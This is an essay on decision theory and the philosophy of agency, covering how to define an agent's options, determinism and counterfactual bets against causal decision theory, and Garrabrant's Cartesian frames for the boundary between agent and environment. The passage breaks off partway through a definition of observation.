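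In *Options Must Be External*, Koon (2020) proposes a list of options that depends on control instead of anatomy. The list starts from the smallest physiological units that a person can consciously control, typically individual muscles and mental faculties. An "atomic movement" specifies what one of these units will do over a short interval. An option assigns an atomic movement to every unit she controls, and her set of options contains every such combination she can perform. If she can't choose to move her hand six micrometres instead of seven, these are not separate options. She gets a new set of options as soon as she can change any part of what she is doing.

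This is close to the finite, clearly defined set that Dillon had in mind, but it is enormous. Someone who controlled only 20 muscles, with five distinguishable settings each, would have up to 5^20 options, or about 95 trillion. Koon accepts this and counts setting off for Damascus left foot first as a different action from setting off right foot first. The set also depends on skill, so practice could enlarge it without adding muscles or neurons.

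### Two buttons and one lamp

An agent can have many more possible output patterns than distinct effects. Suppose buttons A and B each toggle the same lamp, which is off, but B also clicks loudly enough to wake a baby.

| Buttons pressed | Lamp | Baby |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Off | Asleep |
| A | On | Asleep |
| B | On | Awake |
| Both | Off | Awake |

There are four combinations but only two outcomes for the lamp. Information theory has a measure for this, called channel capacity. It is the largest average amount of information that the output of a channel can carry about its input:

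C = max I(A; S)

Here A is the action, S is what the agent later observes, I(A; S) is the information that each carries about the other, and the maximum is over all probability distributions over the actions. Researchers who study artificial agents call this capacity the agent's empowerment. When each action always leads to the same observation, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can bring about. An agent that observes only the lamp therefore has an empowerment of log2(2) = 1 bit, although it takes log2(4) = 2 bits to specify which buttons it presses. If a fault left the lamp in the wrong state 11% of the time, the empowerment would fall to about half a bit.

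An agent that can also hear the baby observes four different outcomes, so its empowerment is 2 bits, even though the buttons and their effects are the same. Empowerment depends on what the agent observes, not on what it wants. A parent out of earshot has an empowerment of 1 bit but still has a reason to press A rather than B.

### Jane at the creek

People can also be unsure what they are able to do. In *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, Hedden (2012) describes a hiker, Jane, who comes to a raging creek. She is able to ford it but has serious doubts about whether she can. Suppose she values getting across at 10, going home at 4, and being swept away at −20, and gives herself a 60% chance of getting across.

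If her options are the things she can actually do, fording the creek is one of them. To ford a creek is to get across it, so the probability of being swept away, given that she fords it, is zero. Fording is then worth 10, and the theory tells her to go in. It has left out the danger by building success into the description of the option. If she instead evaluates deciding to ford the creek, she gets

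0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

and she should go home.

Hedden concludes that a person's options are always decisions. He requires that she be able to take each of her options, that she believe she can, and that anyone with the same beliefs and desires have the same options. To support the last requirement, he imagines a twin of Jane who has the same beliefs and desires but can't ford her own creek. If both turn back, it would be odd to criticise one and not the other. He attributes to Richard Jeffrey and David Lewis the view that options are whatever an agent can bring about, but a blog post, *What are our options? (again)*, says this attribution is mistaken. A line of Jeffrey's that Hedden quotes supports the post. It describes an option as something the agent can be sure is true if he wishes it to be, which would rule out fording the creek as an option for Jane, since she can't be sure that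 she will get across.

Pollock calls the faulty assumption "action omnipotence". Standard decision theory produces sensible recommendations only for actions that an agent can perform infallibly, meaning that she is certain to be able to try and certain to succeed if she does. He argues that no such actions exist, not even mental ones, since an addicted smoker may be unable to decide to stop. People also can't always try. Someone who has watched a wooden block burn up in an incinerator can't try to paint it red. This holds even if the burning was a trick and the block is safe, because her belief that the block is gone prevents her from trying. There is also always some delay between a decision and the action, during which things can go wrong.

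He has another objection to evaluating decisions. Deciding to run for Congress might anger his wife, while actually running might excite her. The consequences of the decision would then be a poor guide to whether he should run.

Pollock keeps ordinary actions as the options and changes how the agent evaluates them:

value of A = P(can try A) × [EV(try A) − EV(do nothing, given that she can try A)]

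EV is the expected value, and "do nothing" means trying none of the alternatives. Pollock's formula subtracts the expected value of doing nothing because some of the value would arrive anyway. Suppose someone will get $10 whatever she does. Action A would add $10, but she has only a 50% chance of being able to try it. Action B would certainly work and would add $1. If she multiplied each total by the chance of being able to try, A would be worth 0.5 × 20 = 10 and B would be worth 11. Pollock's formula gives 0.5 × (20 − 10) = 5 for A and 1 for B, so she should choose A.

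### The marksman

Decisions may also be too coarse to serve as options. In *Objects of Choice*, Schwarz (2020) discusses Jeffrey's example of a marksman aiming at a distant target. The marksman adjusts his stance to the wind and the quality of his rifle, and in effect chooses between thousands of combinations of forces in his joints. The decision "I'll shoot at the target" fits all of them. Describing just one would require specifying the forces, which he doesn't know. If someone offered him a prize for deciding on one exact combination, he could fail to win it without being irrational.

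An adequate set of options therefore has to meet two competing demands. It should distinguish everything the marksman can choose to do, but no option should include a fact he is unsure of.

Schwarz meets both demands by giving the agent labels. The model of a robot, for instance, contains a label for each command it can send to its motors. The label doesn't describe the command or its effects. The robot learns that a certain label usually goes with moving left, perhaps with probability 0.8, and lowers that probability to 0.5 when it finds that the floor is slippery. Schwarz thinks we should model human decisions in the same way, with a label for each internal state that controls behaviour.

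This gives Dillon much of what he wanted, because the options form a definite set and the agent doesn't have to know what they are in physical terms. But it also makes the set less informative, since the agent can't tell from a list of labels what it can do until it has learned what each one leads to. Schwarz admits that human movement seems to involve a hierarchy of control systems, while decision theory assumes a single point at which beliefs and desires turn into action. He idealises the hierarchy away, a response he calls "lazy". So when the model is applied to a person, it assumes that there is one level at which to attach the labels.

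### An imp that blocks the best decision

These accounts give Jane the same advice, but they disagree about what the woman in a case of Koon's should do. She has some savings and can invest them, spend them on lottery tickets or jump into a woodchipper. Investing is clearly best and the woodchipper clearly worst. She doesn't know that an imp is watching her brain and will stop her if she is about to decide to invest.

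| Account | What she compares | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Hedden | The decisions she can make | Nothing is what she ought to do |
| Koon | Bodily and mental actions she can actually perform | Buy the tickets |
| Pollock | Ordinary actions, weighted by her chance of being able to try them | Invest |
| Schwarz | Labels for her control states | Outside the scope of decision theory |

Hedden says that someone in this position can't exercise her rational capacities, so the demands of rationality don't apply to her. Koon objects that it would still be irrational to choose the woodchipper. Schwarz restricts decision theory to agents who have full control over their decisions, which has much the same effect as Hedden's answer. If we apply Pollock's formula, investing gets the highest value, because she has no reason to doubt that she can try to invest.

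Koon also has a general argument against the requirement that people with the same mental states have the same options:

1. Anyone could have a mental duplicate who is about to die, perhaps under a bus that she hasn't seen.
2. The duplicate has no time to do anything, even to make a decision, so she has no options.
3. If options depended only on mental states, nobody else would have any options either.

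The argument succeeds if having an option requires being able to take it. It shows that whether an act is performable depends on the world, even when the act is a decision. But someone deliberating can use only what she believes about the world. An onlooker who knows about the imp can give her the good advice to buy the tickets, but she has no way to arrive at it herself. Koon concedes a related weakness in the account, which implies that she did what she ought to have done if she freely chose the tickets while believing that she could have invested.

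### When one description covers several actions

The recommended action can change depending on how finely the options are divided. Hedden discusses Professor Procrastinate, an academic invited to write an article. Suppose that accepting and writing it is worth 10, accepting and not writing it is worth −5, and declining is worth 0. The professor is 90% sure that if she accepts, she won't write it. If her options are accept and decline, accepting has an expected value of 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−5) = −3.5, so she should decline. If her options are accept and write, accept and don't write, and decline, the best is to accept and write.

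Hedden avoids the conflict by considering only the decisions the agent can make now. She expects that if she decided now to accept and write, she would accept but then put off the writing. So, given what she expects, "accept and write" isn't performable, and the finer list should not include it. She has to predict whether she will write, as she would any event outside her control.

Descriptions can also be too coarse. In another of Hedden's examples, someone would like to stay at home instead of going to church, but believes that God punishes people who decide to miss church and spares those who oversleep. Suppose that church is worth 0, a morning at home is worth 5, and the punishment costs 100. If she thinks that she would almost certainly be at home only because her alarm had failed, say with probability 0.99, then staying at home is worth

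0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × (−95) = 4

to someone who follows evidential decision theory (EDT). But she can't decide to oversleep by accident. The only version she can choose is the deliberate one, which is worth −95.

Causal inference, the study of working out what causes what from data, has the same difficulty. In *Towards a Grounded Theory of Causation for Embodied AI*, Cohen (2022) notes that scientists usually have a fairly clear idea of what a variable such as cholesterol level means and what intervening on it would involve. They rely on human knowledge that a robot doesn't have, and even for people the idea can be less clear than it seems. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a patient's risk of a heart attack is 10% without treatment. Two drugs would lower her cholesterol to the same level, but because their side effects differ, her risk would be 5% with drug A and 12% with drug B. What her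 risk would be if her cholesterol were lower therefore depends on which drug lowers it.

The answer depends on how her cholesterol is lowered. An average over patients would depend on how many took each drug. If half took each, the average risk would be 8.5% and lowering cholesterol would look beneficial, but it would look harmful if more than five in seven took drug B. If the patient can choose the drug herself, the average is the wrong basis for her decision, because she has three options and drug A is the best of them.

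One could reply that the question does have a definite answer, given a causal model in which one can set cholesterol from outside. Setting it to the lower level might give a risk of 4%, to which side effects add 1 percentage point for drug A and 8 for drug B. This is a valid counterfactual, and a company designing a new drug would want to know the answer. But it doesn't describe anything the patient can do, since no available drug changes only cholesterol.

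### Interventions that nobody can carry out

Chakraborty, Pym and Caulfield (2026) describe an "intervention–feasibility gap" in *A Resource-Aware Structural Causal Semantics for Feasibility Analysis of Counterfactuals*. In their example, a human operator aborts an automated process if an alarm sounds and there is enough time to respond. Otherwise something bad happens. The alarm sounds, but there isn't enough time. Setting "the human aborts" to true in the model removes the bad outcome. This doesn't show that the operator could have prevented it, because the intervention bypasses the time limit that stopped her. The people who might have prevented it are those who decided how fast the process runs and how early the alarm sounds.

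Their remedy leaves the causal model as it is and adds a record of the variables each agent controls, the resources she needs to set each one, and the conditions under which she may do so, given what she can observe. An agent could have brought about an outcome only if some sequence of steps would have led to it, and each step would have been permitted and within her remaining resources when she reached it. If an operator has one access key, and opening either of two valves uses it up, she can open either valve but not both, whereas an ordinary causal model allows an intervention that opens both.

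Chakraborty and colleagues prove that their account reduces to the ordinary one when every step is free and always permitted. They also prove that deciding whether an agent has a suitable sequence of limited length is NP-complete. A proposed sequence is easy to check, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly, so an agent may be unable to work out that it can do something.

Their account starts with a list of the variables each agent controls, so it doesn't explain where that list comes from. Aborting in time, like pressing a jammed button, has a determinate outcome, but the agent can't do it. Cohen also allows for such cases. People can reason about what would happen to the tides if we removed the moon, though nobody knows how to remove it.

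### Fine enough to choose

More detail doesn't always help an agent that has to act. Cohen thinks that individual motor commands make uninteresting interventions for a robot, and prefers to model skills such as picking up a domino. He gives a condition for when a simplified model of an action is accurate. Let x be a function that turns a detailed state s of the world into a simplified one. The model is accurate if, for every s,

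x(result of the detailed action in s) = result of the simplified action in x(s)

In words, acting and then simplifying gives the same result as simplifying and then acting. If x keeps only the state of the lamp, "press one of the two buttons" meets this condition, because either button toggles the lamp. If x also keeps whether the baby is asleep, the result depends on which button is pressed, so A and B must be different actions in the model.

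Choosing well requires less than this. Suppose two options each cover several finer versions. If the worst version of the first has a higher expected value than the best version of the second, the agent can choose the first without distinguishing the versions. If drug B's risk were 7% instead of 12%, the patient could decide to have treatment before knowing which drug she would get. She would still gain by choosing drug A afterwards, but that is a separate decision.

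Schwarz defends everyday decision-making in a similar way. Someone deciding whether to eat a berry from a bush could pick it in countless ways, and there is a remote chance that she has just become paralysed. She can usually ignore both facts because considering them wouldn't change what she should do, but she can't ignore the chance that the berry is poisonous. "Eat a blueberry" is therefore a bad description of her option if she doesn't know what kind of berry it is, while "eat a berry from this bush" will normally do.

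Koon considers grouping actions by their expected value and rejects the idea. Someone might save five dogs by volunteering at a pound, or by working overtime and donating her pay. The two could be equally good, but they are obviously different actions. This is a convincing objection to a theory of what actions are. But someone deciding whether to help the dogs or stay on the sofa can still treat the two as one option for now, though she will have to distinguish them before she acts.

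This suggests that an agent needs to specify her options only in as much detail as could affect her decision. She must be able to perform each option as she describes it, so if she doubts that she will get across the creek, her option is "start wading" rather than "ford the creek". The outcomes need to be only determinate enough that no remaining uncertainty about what she is choosing could reverse her ranking of the options. None of this requires counting neurons or pins. But she usually has to judge which details matter before she has worked out what difference they make, and she may be wrong. For example, a parent who has never heard button B click would treat pressing either button as the same option, "turn on the lamp", and would learn to distinguish them only after the click woke the baby.

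## Can an agent have options if the laws of physics mention none?

Someone deciding whether to eat a berry can describe her options in as much detail as her decision requires. A complete physical description of the same scene would give the state of every particle in her body and in the bush, but it wouldn't mention inputs, outputs or choices. This was dxu's point against Dillon. By itself it doesn't show much, because the description wouldn't mention berries or bushes either, and nobody concludes from this that they don't exist.

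The objection is much harder to answer if the laws are deterministic, meaning that the complete state of the world at one time allows only one future. The physical facts then seem to rule out all her options but one. If they determine that she will eat the berry, she could leave it only if the past or the laws were different, and she has no influence over either. Chance events in physics wouldn't obviously help. If the decay of an atom in her brain settled whether she ate, two futures would be possible, but she would have no more control over which one came about.

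### A model of the whole universe

Judea Pearl reaches a similar difficulty from the theory of causation. In *The Art and Science of Cause and Effect*, the lecture that forms the epilogue of his book *Causality*, he describes a device with two parts. One doubles an input X to give Y, and the other adds 1 to Y to give Z:

Y = 2X

Z = Y + 1

To find out what would happen if someone forced Y to be 0, we delete the equation for Y, put Y = 0 in its place, and get Z = 1. But we can rearrange the same equations as Y = Z − 1 and X = Y/2, which describe a device that runs the other way. Forcing Y to be 0 in that device makes X equal to 0 and does nothing to Z. We can also combine the equations into a pair such as

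2X − 2Y + Z = 1

2X + 2Y − 3Z = −3

This pair has exactly the same solutions, but neither equation is the one for Y, so we can't tell which to delete.

Pearl thinks the equations of physics are similarly symmetrical and do not mark one quantity as the cause of another. He accepts that in a model of the entire universe, "causality disappears because interventions disappear". Nothing remains outside the model to force Y to take a value.

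Pearl answers that scientists rarely study the entire universe. An investigator picks one part to study and treats the rest as background, and interventions come from the background. He illustrates this with a drawing by Descartes of a hand and an eye. If the investigator studies only the object the person sees, the motion of the hand causes a ray of light to change its angle. If she studies only the brain, the ray of light causes the hand to move, even though the particles behave identically in both cases.

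This works well for an investigator who is separate from what she studies, but the person in the drawing will find it harder to use. To ask what would happen if she moved her hand, she must treat her brain as background and leave it out of her model, even though it will determine whether the hand moves. If she puts her brain back in, her intervention disappears, as it did in the model of the universe.

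One of Pearl's examples suggests when an agent can safely leave out the influences on her own choice. Economists build a model from years in which governments raised and lowered taxes in response to economic conditions. To compare two tax rates now, they should cut the link from conditions to taxes and ask how each rate would work under the same conditions. The officials who choose the rate are part of the economy, and economic conditions will probably influence them again. Cutting the link is still right as long as the conditions would be the same whichever rate they chose.

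An agent inside the world can therefore use Pearl's method, but she has to know what would stay the same if she acted differently. An experimenter who assigns treatments by tossing a coin can be fairly sure of this, but someone making up her mind usually can't be that sure about her own brain.

Fields (2014), in *Building the Observer into the System*, argues that no observer is outside what she observes. Recording one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so observation always involves a physical interaction. This is so little energy that treating the observer as detached usually does no harm. Fields also holds that if observers are fully part of the world, we must be able to move the line between observer and observed without changing how the world behaves. If so, an agent can't learn where to draw Pearl's line by studying how particles behave.

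### List's two levels

The philosopher Christian List replies more directly to the argument from determinism. In *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise* (2012), he agrees that an agent with a free choice must be able to do otherwise, but denies that deterministic physics would prevent this.

A future is physically possible if it is consistent with the laws of physics and the complete physical history so far. List says that an action is possible for an agent if it is consistent with her history as our best theory of agents describes it, in terms of her beliefs, her desires and her large-scale surroundings. The physical state of the world fully determines her state at this level, but many physical states can realise the same agent-level state. Moving one atom in her brain, for example, wouldn't normally change what she believes.

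Suppose that the world can be in four physical states at noon, and that the laws give each of them exactly one successor.

| Physical state at noon | Agent-level state at noon | Physical state at 12:01 | Agent-level state at 12:01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | Thirsty, at the counter | q1 | Drinking tea |
| p2 | Thirsty, at the counter | q2 | Drinking coffee |
| p3 | Asleep | q3 | Asleep |
| p4 | Asleep | q4 | Asleep |

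Each physical state has only one possible future. But p1 and p2 are the same state at the agent level, and that state can lead to tea or to coffee, so both are possible for her. If she is asleep, she has only one possible future at either level, so a coarser description doesn't always add possibilities.

List's definition covers the agent's whole history, not just her present state. If p1 could arise only if she had decided on tea the night before, and p2 only if she had decided on coffee, her agent-level histories would already differ at noon, and each might allow only one future. List proves that deterministic physics is compatible with open futures at the agent level, but this doesn't show that people have them. He accepts that people couldn't do otherwise if their psychology were deterministic, but he thinks we are unlikely to discover that it is, because genes, upbringing and similar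 factors explain only part of the variation in how people behave.

An easier way to reconcile options with determinism is to say that drinking coffee is performable for her as long as she would do it if she decided to, which can be true even when the laws and the past guarantee that she will decide on tea. List considers this reading too weak to capture what she can do, because it would also credit alternatives to someone with an obsession so deep that she could never try them. He has a point, since an option that someone could never decide on isn't much use to her when she is deliberating.

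### Is the openness only in the description?

The obvious objection is that the woman at the counter is really in either p1 or p2. If she is in p1, she will drink tea, and "coffee is possible" seems to mean only that the description is too coarse to rule it out. Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher level phenomenon*, states the stronger requirement that the world could unfold in more than one way given its actual past and laws. List's account meets this requirement only when we describe the past in agent-level terms.

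List expects critics to say that he has defined free will into existence. He replies that beliefs and desires don't appear in physics either, and few people doubt that they are real. In his view, we should accept whatever our best theories of a subject require. Our best theories of agents are versions of decision theory and game theory, which give every agent a set of options. In these theories, adding or removing an option can change what we should expect people to do even if nobody takes that option, which would be puzzling if nobody could have taken it.

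He also draws on the linguist Angelika Kratzer's argument that "can" always means "can, in view of" something. A traveller can get from London to Paris by plane, train or bus in view of the transport available, but perhaps only by bus in view of her budget. Similarly, a judge who asks whether a murderer could have acted otherwise isn't asking whether he could have done so in view of the position of every particle.

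This is a good defence of the claim that options are as real as beliefs. It doesn't yet distinguish an agent from a tossed coin, which also has two open futures if we describe it coarsely enough. List notes that his model can explain how chance arises in a deterministic world. On his project page, *Free will, determinism, and chance*, he requires two further things for free will, intentional agency and causal control over one's actions, and a coin has neither. But control depends on what would happen if the agent acted differently, and List's model doesn't settle that. Suppose the woman is in p1 and drinks tea. If she had chosen coffee, would the world have been in p2 at noon, or would it have been in p1 and a law of physics would have been broken?

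### Betting on the past and the laws

Ordinarily nobody needs to answer this question, but causal decision theory (CDT) gives an answer. As *Decision-making under determinism* explains, an agent who rates her options by their effects should hold fixed whatever she can't influence, including the past and the laws of nature. But if determinism is true, the past and the laws together allow only one action, so she can't hold both fixed while imagining doing something else.

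Many causal decision theorists follow David Lewis's account of counterfactuals. To work out what would have happened if someone had acted differently, we imagine a world with the same past as ours until shortly before the act. A small violation of our laws of physics, which Lewis called a miracle, then leads to the different act, and everything afterwards obeys those laws again.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed devised bets that use this account to argue against CDT. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* presents one in which an agent is certain that determinism is true and must either raise her arm or keep it down. Let P be the proposition that yesterday's state of the universe and the actual laws together guarantee that she keeps it down.

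| Option | If P is true | If P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the arm | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| Keep it down | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

She can't influence yesterday or the laws, so CDT gives P the same probability x whichever option she is considering:

f(raise) = 10x − 1(1 − x) = 11x − 1

f(keep down) = 1x − 10(1 − x) = 11x − 10

Raising her arm comes out $9 better for every value of x. But if she raises it, P is false and she loses $1, and if she keeps it down, P is true and she wins $1. She knows this before she chooses, so under CDT she should choose a certain loss over a certain gain, because CDT gives weight to a $10 prize that she could win only if a law of nature broke. Evidential decision theory (EDT) gives the right answer here, since it values raising her arm at −$1 and keeping it down at $1.

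In Ahmed's other bet, the agent is confident in a deterministic law, L. She must assert L or deny it, and she cares only about saying something true. Suppose, for example, that she is 95% confident in L, thinks she is equally likely to assert or deny it, and believes that if L is false, some past event violated it.

| Case | Probability | If she asserted L | If she denied L |
|---|---|---|---|
| L is true and she will assert it | 0.475 | True | True |
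| L is true and she will deny it | 0.475 | False | False |
| L is false | 0.05 | False | True |

In the top row, denying L would have required a breach of L, which would have made the denial true. In the middle row, asserting L would have required a breach, which would have made the assertion false. Under CDT, the expected value of asserting L is 0.475 and that of denying it is 0.525, so CDT recommends denying a law she is 95% confident in. Changing how likely she is to assert L doesn't change the recommendation, because denial is always 0.05 ahead.

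Another view holds the laws fixed and lets the past vary, so that if the agent had acted differently, the whole of history would have been slightly different. Kment accepts that this view handles both of Ahmed's bets but constructs a third that defeats it. The agent bets on whether the laws, whatever they are, together with the universe's actual state yesterday, guarantee that she keeps her arm down. Since the laws now stay the same whichever option she imagines, CDT again treats the bet as independent of her choice and recommends raising her arm. CDT therefore gets some bet wrong whether the agent holds the past or the laws fixed.

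### What should the agent hold constant?

Some defenders of CDT, including Jordan Howard Sobel and James Joyce, reply that these bets involve no real decision, because whatever the agent does, she couldn't have done anything else. Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, object that on Sobel's version, nobody who believed in determinism would ever face a decision.

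Joyce avoids this by looking at how the agent frames her problem. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella can consider the states "rain" and "no rain", neither of which settles what she will do, whereas Ahmed's bets force the agent to consider states that do settle it. Kment responds with a case in which an agent who is very confident, but not certain, that determinism is true must bet for or against it. Betting on determinism wins a million dollars if it is true and nothing otherwise. Betting against it loses a million if it is true and wins $1 otherwise. If only the indeterministic case offers a real choice, she should ignore the deterministic case and bet against determinism to win the dollar, which looks absurd.

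Sandgren and Williamson's own proposal, Selective Causal Decision Theory, modifies CDT. For each option, the agent discards any outcome she is certain would require a breach of the laws. She then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1 and applies CDT as usual. In the bet on the past, this leaves a loss of $1 for raising her arm and a gain of $1 for keeping it down, so she keeps it down. In ordinary decisions she doesn't know which outcomes would require a breach, so she discards nothing and follows CDT. Sandgren and Williamson don't settle what she should do if she is only 99% sure that an outcome would break the laws.

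The filter works on outcomes, so it misses breaches that don't rule out a whole outcome. In another of Kment's bets, someone tossed a coin yesterday that had a 40% chance of landing heads. If the agent raises her arm, she wins $1 if P is true or the coin landed heads. If she keeps it down, she wins $1 if P is true and the coin landed tails. She is certain of determinism, so P is false if she raises her arm and true if she doesn't. Her real chances of winning are therefore 40% and 60%, and she should keep it down. But she could win or lose with either option without a breach of the laws, so the filter discards nothing. The theory then calculates

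f(raise) = x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.4 + 0.6x

f(keep down) = 0.6x

and tells her to raise her arm.

Selective CDT doesn't handle the bet on the laws either. In *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, Williamson and Sandgren (2021) blame this failure on the standard account of counterfactuals. Kment reports that one remedy they propose is to let the agent hold both the past and the laws fixed, even when this means imagining something impossible. This specifies what stays constant, but it handles both of Ahmed's bets only when combined with the filter, and Kment shows that the combination still fails in the case of the coin.

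According to Kment, the agent should accept every fact that her decision doesn't causally affect, including the past and the laws, and rate each option on the assumption that it is compatible with those facts. If she is certain of determinism, assuming that she could raise her arm means assuming that P is false. Raising it is then worth −1 in the original bet and has a 40% chance of winning in the bet with the coin, as it should. She follows CDT if she is certain that the unaffected facts leave all her options open, and EDT if she is certain that they settle what she will do. If she is certain of neither, she uses a weighted average of the two.

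This is the most complete answer of the three, but many causal decision theorists won't accept one of its consequences. In some versions of Newcomb's problem, where someone has already predicted the agent's choice, becoming certain of determinism would reverse what she ought to do. Sandgren and Williamson wanted to avoid this result, though Solomon, in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, doubts that they succeed in every case. Kment's rule also requires the agent to know which facts her decision affects, which is close to knowing where to draw Pearl's line between what is inside and outside the model.

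Under determinism, Kment's agent considers each option, such as raising her arm or keeping it down, against the pasts that allow it rather than against a single past. List doesn't discuss Ahmed's bets, but his model suggests the same procedure. The woman at the counter can hold fixed her thirst and her location, and think of tea as following from p1 and coffee from p2. Neither option breaks a law, and the pasts differ only in a way that her agent-level description leaves out.

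However, how well the procedure works depends on the description. In the kitten case, someone who leaves the parasite out of the description lets it vary with her choice, so she treats petting as bad news, as EDT does. If the description includes whether she is infected, the infection stays fixed, and she should pet the kitten.

The objection from physics is therefore right that an agent's options are not among the basic items of physics. Dillon accepted this when he called the concept of an agent an abstraction. But her options can still be defined when we describe her as an agent, because at that level she can have several even if her particles have only one future. She also doesn't usually have to decide whether the past or the laws would have been different if she had chosen otherwise. Someone choosing whether to take an umbrella gets the same answer either way, because neither a tiny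 miracle in her brain nor a slightly different arrangement of its atoms this morning would normally change the chance of rain.

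## Is there one correct boundary between agent and environment?

When we describe someone as an agent, we give her options, such as whether to take an umbrella, but we must also specify where she ends and her environment begins. There is usually more than one way to draw this boundary. Garrabrant and Demski raised this problem in 2018, and Garrabrant later developed a framework that treats the boundary as one of many ways to divide up a set of possible worlds. Other researchers have looked for a test that would find the boundary in the system itself.

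### The umbrella as a matrix

*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020) defines a frame as a set A of options for the agent, a set E of options for the environment, and a function that takes one option from each set and returns a possible world. In his example, the agent's options are to carry an umbrella or not, the environment's are rain or sun, and the agent has to choose without knowing the weather.

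| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | ur | us |
| No umbrella | nr | ns |

The world ur is the one in which she has an umbrella and it rains, and so on. A fact about the world is a set of possible worlds. For example, "she has an umbrella" is the set {ur, us}, and "it rains" is {ur, nr}.

Let S be any such set, and let a·e be the world that results when the agent takes option a and the environment takes option e. Garrabrant then defines four things an agent may be able to do:

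- She can ensure S if she has an option a such that a·e is in S for every e. In other words, some row lies entirely inside S.
- She can prevent S if some row lies entirely outside S.
- She controls S if she can both ensure and prevent it.
- She observes S if, for any two of her options, she has an option that gives the same result as the first whenever S holds and the same result as the second whenever it doesn't.

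In this matrix, she controls whether she has an umbrella, but not whether she is caught in the rain without one, which is the set {nr}. She can prevent that by carrying the umbrella, but she can't ensure it, because the sun may shine. She doesn't observe the rain, since she has no option of carrying the umbrella only if it rains.

If she can look out of the window first, she gains two options.

| | Rain | Sun |
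|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | ur | us |
| No umbrella | nr | ns |
| Umbrella only if it rains | ur | ns |
| Umbrella only if it is sunny | nr | us |

She now observes whether it is raining. She also controls whether her umbrella matches the weather, because the third row ensures that it does and the fourth ensures that it doesn't.

The new options look like policies built from the simpler ones, "umbrella" and "no umbrella". But the framework does not treat either pair as more basic. As *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* points out, we could equally start with "match the weather" and "do the opposite" and build "always carry an umbrella" from those.

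No agent can observe something she controls. Suppose an agent controls whether she carries an umbrella and could also observe whether she is carrying it. She would then need an option like "if I have an umbrella, leave it at home, and if I don't, carry it". No such option can exist, because she would have the umbrella exactly when she didn't have it. The distinction between what an agent controls and what she observes is thus roughly like the one between outputs and inputs, but it doesn't assume that she has any channels.

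Garrabrant also adds a third column to the matrix, in which a meteor strikes before the agent is born, so every option leads to the same world. A dualistic agent like AIXI has no straightforward way to represent its own destruction, but a frame can do so with a column like this one. With the column added, however, the agent no longer controls anything, since she can't ensure that she has an umbrella whichever row she chooses. She can still ensure that she has one if there is no meteor, so we can say that she controls her umbrella only if we set the meteor aside, as people do in practice.

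### Moving the boundary

In these matrices, the agent controls the umbrella but not the weather. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) describes two operations that move the boundary. Externalizing transfers some of the agent's choice to the environment, and internalizing transfers some of the environment's choice to the agent.

We can apply both to the first matrix, where she doesn't know the weather. Its four possible worlds have 2⁴ = 16 subsets, so there are 16 facts that an agent might control or observe. Two are trivial, because one is true in every world and the other in none.

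| What counts as the agent | Rows | Columns | Facts controlled | Facts observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bystander, with the choice of umbrella externalized | 1 | 4 | 0 | 16 |
| The person | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 (the trivial ones) |
| The person and the weather together, with the weather internalized | 4 | 1 | 14 | 2 (the trivial ones) |

The bystander "observes" everything only in a technical sense. She has one option, so any plan that depends on the facts amounts to taking that option. Still, moving the boundary changes the number of facts the agent controls from 0 to 2 to 14, even though the possible worlds stay the same.

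Widening the agent's boundary can also create control that no smaller agent has. Suppose a brother and sister each have a button that toggles a lamp, they must choose at the same time whether to press, and the lamp is initially off.

| | Brother waits | Brother presses |
|---|---|---|
| Sister waits | Off | On |
| Sister presses | On | Off |

Each row contains both "on" and "off", so the sister can't ensure either outcome. By symmetry, neither can her brother. But if we draw the boundary around both of them, the pair is a single agent with four options and one column, so it controls the lamp completely.

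Garrabrant and colleagues call the sister a multiplicative subagent of the pair, because each of the pair's options combines one of hers with one of her brother's. They call an agent who has given up some of her options an additive subagent of her earlier self. In their example, a driver can take the seaside road, the highway or a country road. If she commits to avoiding the country road, she becomes an agent with two options who faces the same weather as before.

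### What a frame takes for granted

*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* treats an agent's ability to choose freely from a set of available actions as its most fundamental building block. The framework is a theory of what agents could do, and it leaves what they will or should do to other theories.

We therefore can't derive a frame directly from the laws of physics. The umbrella matrix needs an entry in all four cells. If the agent takes her umbrella and it rains, a complete record of what happened fills in only ur, and so do deterministic laws applied to the actual state of the world this morning. Someone has to supply the other three entries, which requires saying what would have happened if she had left the umbrella at home. List's possibilities for agents could help fill in the matrix, but the framework assumes that the matrix is already complete.

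Frames also don't identify which side is the agent. Every frame has a dual, which swaps the rows and columns and is an equally valid frame mathematically. In the dual of the umbrella matrix, the weather is the agent, with rain and sun as its options, and people with or without umbrellas are its environment. Demski and Garrabrant had said that dividing the universe into an agent and everything else was most of the work of solving a decision problem. A Cartesian frame records a division already made and lets us compare it with others.

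### What counts as observing

In *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant (2021) tries to infer from probabilities which variables are basic and which come from combinations of others, without starting from a given list of variables. A factored set describes each possible world by its value on several independent factors, much as coordinates describe a point.

In the umbrella example, suppose it rains on 30% of days and the agent carries an umbrella on 40% of days, whatever the weather. Knowing whether she has her umbrella tells us nothing about whether it is raining. But it tells us something about whether her choice matches the weather, meaning that she has an umbrella when it rains and none when it doesn't. Her choice matches on 30% of the days when she carries the umbrella and 70% of the days when she doesn't. The umbrella and the rain therefore behave like separate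 factors, while matching behaves like a combination of the two. Unlike Cartesian frames, this gives us a reason to treat "umbrella" and "no umbrella" as her basic options.

The method doesn't always find the factors. If the chances of rain and of an umbrella were both exactly one half, any two of the three variables would be independent, so the probabilities would not favour any pair. (Garrabrant mentions four equally likely possibilities as an obstacle to one use of the theory.) Even when the method finds the factors, it doesn't identify which one is the agent.

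In the same paper, Garrabrant proposes a new definition of observation. The agent observes an event E if two conditions hold:

1. Her choice has no effect on whether E happens.
2. When E does not happen, her choice has no effect on anything she cares about.

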